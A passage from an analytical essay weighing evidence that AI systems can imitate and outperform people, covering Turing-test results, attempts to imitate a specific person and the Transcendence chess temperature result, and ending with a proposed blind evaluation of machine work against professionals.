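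Twin studies test the strictest reading of step 1, which requires the machine to do what a particular person would do. The argument doesn't always need that much, since a machine could replace an accountant without knowing how the accountant votes. Surveys have no right answers, so a twin that gives an opinion the person doesn't hold has not done a job badly. The weak results on new material are more worrying for step 1, because any broad class of situations will contain a lot of new material.

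### Passing for human in conversation

To pass a Turing test, a machine has to behave like a person, which is easier than behaving like a particular person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then had to say which was the person. The first two experiments used 284 participants and five-minute conversations. Some models had only minimal instructions, while others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) gives the results of a third experiment, which lasted fifteen minutes.

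| Machine | Persona | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |

The percentages are how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the interrogator would have to guess. GPT-4.5's 73% therefore means interrogators could tell it from a person but misjudged which was which. Mahoney pointed out this weakness in Turing's test. Interrogators mostly made small talk and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" rather than intelligence.

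*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. In games with no time limit, played by students and staff at a New Zealand university, 36 of 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. For comparison, the study also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 of 37 interrogators got it right. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that other machines may have passed because of short time limits. That is possible, since their games against the computer lasted about 14 minutes on average. But their interrogators were not significantly more accurate in longer games, and GPT-5 passed at fifteen minutes. The older model and different prompt they used are at least as good an explanation, given how badly GPT-4o did without a persona.

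A harder test is whether a machine can pass for a specific person among people who know that person. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of private messages to build a system that imitated one co-author. Friends and colleagues who had to tell the two apart chose the real co-author in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed instead with a friend pretending to be the co-author, they chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds.

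Neither result differs significantly from guessing. With only 20 rounds, a score of 13 fits a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so the system might be nearly perfect or fairly easy to spot. It imitated only one person, on set topics such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper. Wellyanto and colleagues mention a separate experiment in which the imitations failed when acquaintances ranked possible replies to messages, but did far better with strangers.

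Together, the Turing tests support step 1 for short, casual conversations between strangers, provided somebody gives the model a suitable character to play. They provide little evidence about work. The fifteen-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages, probably a few hundred words, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu guessed that a model would have to go undetected for at least 3,000 tokens before it could transform the economy.

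### How a model can outplay the people it learned from

A model trained to imitate people can perform better than the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model only to predict the next move in records of human games, and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in those records.

The explanation lies in how the model chooses among the moves it considers likely. If it gives move i a probability of pᵢ, it plays that move with a probability proportional to:

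pᵢ^(1/T)

The temperature, T, controls how the model chooses its moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts the players would. As the temperature falls towards 0, it plays the most likely move more and more often. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low temperature can make a model better than the people it learned from.

Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in each of two positions. In the first, the other 60% split evenly among three different mistakes, while in the second, the other 60% all make the same mistake. The table shows how often the model plays the best move.

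| Temperature | Three different mistakes | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the sampling temperature of a model trained on amateur chess games works like taking a vote among the players. It removes mistakes that differ from player to player but makes shared mistakes worse, so the model surpasses the players only if most of their mistakes are not shared. This method also can't produce a move that none of the players would consider, so it won't bring the model to the level of the chess engine Stockfish.

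This result bears on step 4, because it gives the machine an advantage without any extra tool or knowledge. It also shows how a model can become more skilful while becoming a worse model of people. Each move is one that a player might well have made, but none of the players would have played a whole game without the usual blunders. Similarly, Peng and colleagues got the best results from their digital twins by setting the temperature to 0, although the twins were already less varied than real people.

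The chess model is evidence that a model can beat the people in its training data, who need not be experts. None of the other experiments measured expert performance either. Tests of actual work, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, provide better evidence about expert performance.

### How far step 1 holds, and how to test it

Present systems come close to meeting step 1 in casual text conversations of up to fifteen minutes, if "what a person would do" means what some person might do. After a long interview with a particular person, they can also model that person's answers to survey questions about familiar subjects fairly well. In simple laboratory tasks, Centaur predicts choices better than psychologists' earlier theories, though mostly when it is given the person's earlier choices. In economic games and new situations, present systems do hardly better than a guess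 based on the average person or on a few demographic details. Nobody has shown that they can model an expert through a long piece of work, which is the most important case for the argument.

Differences between the machine's behaviour and people's could weaken the argument only if they make the machine worse at a task. Most of these experiments can't identify such differences because they measure how closely the machine resembles people, not how well it does the task.

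A better test would measure both how good a machine's work is and how closely it resembles a professional's. Evaluators would first specify a class of work, such as everything that accountants do on a computer, and draw a random sample of new tasks from it, including long ones. Each professional would do the same tasks twice, some weeks apart, and the machine would do them once, without seeing the professional's attempts. Colleagues would then compare the machine's result with the professional's first attempt, without knowing which was which, and say which was better and which they thought was the professional's. The second attempts would show how closely professionals match their own earlier work.

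The machine would meet step 1 for that class of tasks if the colleagues could tell its work from the professional's no more often than they could tell apart two attempts by the professional. It would meet the standard in step 3 if they preferred its work at least half the time, even if they could easily recognise it. Evaluators would have to report results for each kind of task separately, because a single exception would rule out dominance.

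Showing that a machine does a task about as well as professionals would take far more data than the 20 rounds that Wellyanto et al. ran. If the machine is exactly as good as the professionals, evaluators need about 620 comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that colleagues prefer its work at least 45% of the time. Testing a job with twenty kinds of task would take more than 12,000 comparisons.
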